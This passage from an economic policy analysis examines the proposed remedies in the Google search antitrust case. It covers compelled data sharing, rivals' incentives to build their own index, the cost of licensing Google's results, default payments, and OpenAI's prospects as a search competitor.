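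Compelled sharing could make Google less willing to invest if competitors benefited from every improvement. But this argument of Google's conflicts with its long-standing claim that extra user data quickly loses value, which Allcott and colleagues' estimate of a tiny shift in market share supports. If that claim is right, Google would keep nearly all the reward for improving its search engine. This is also a problem for the government, because the smaller the harm to Google, the less the remedy is likely to help competition.

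Rivals may also stop investing if they can rent good results. Yahoo gave up crawling once it could buy from Bing. Take a search engine with 50 million US searches a day that sends 40% of them to Google at half a cent each:

20 million × $0.005 × 365 ≈ $37 million a year

An index of 30 billion pages would cost more than twice as much. The falling limit is supposed to make the company build one anyway, but it could instead pay Microsoft for the rest of its results and build very little of its own index. The yearly check on its investment plans is the main safeguard against this.

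If the limit falls too quickly, a serious rival could lose access to Google's results before it can replace them. Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo doubted that a competitor could match Google's scale even in ten to fifteen years. A company that still needed Google for a fifth of its queries when the licence ended would have to accept worse answers or go back to Bing.

### Data without distribution

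Better data doesn't get a search engine onto people's phones. The states want the appeals court to ban Google from paying for default positions. They argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

Data alone is probably not enough for a small search engine. Google's click records would have improved Neeva's rankings but would not have brought it the regular users it lacked. DuckDuckGo already has users, so it could benefit more, but people respond only weakly to better results.

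OpenAI, by contrast, has over a billion ChatGPT users, whom it gained without Google's permission or a default setting, but its index still lacks many obscure pages. A list of those pages and a record of which ones people want could help it more than another place on a phone's home screen. The European order lets OpenAI use such records for search from 2027, unless the court in Luxembourg suspends the order. In the United States, OpenAI could also fill gaps with Google's live results, but only if the queries ChatGPT writes don't count as synthetic.
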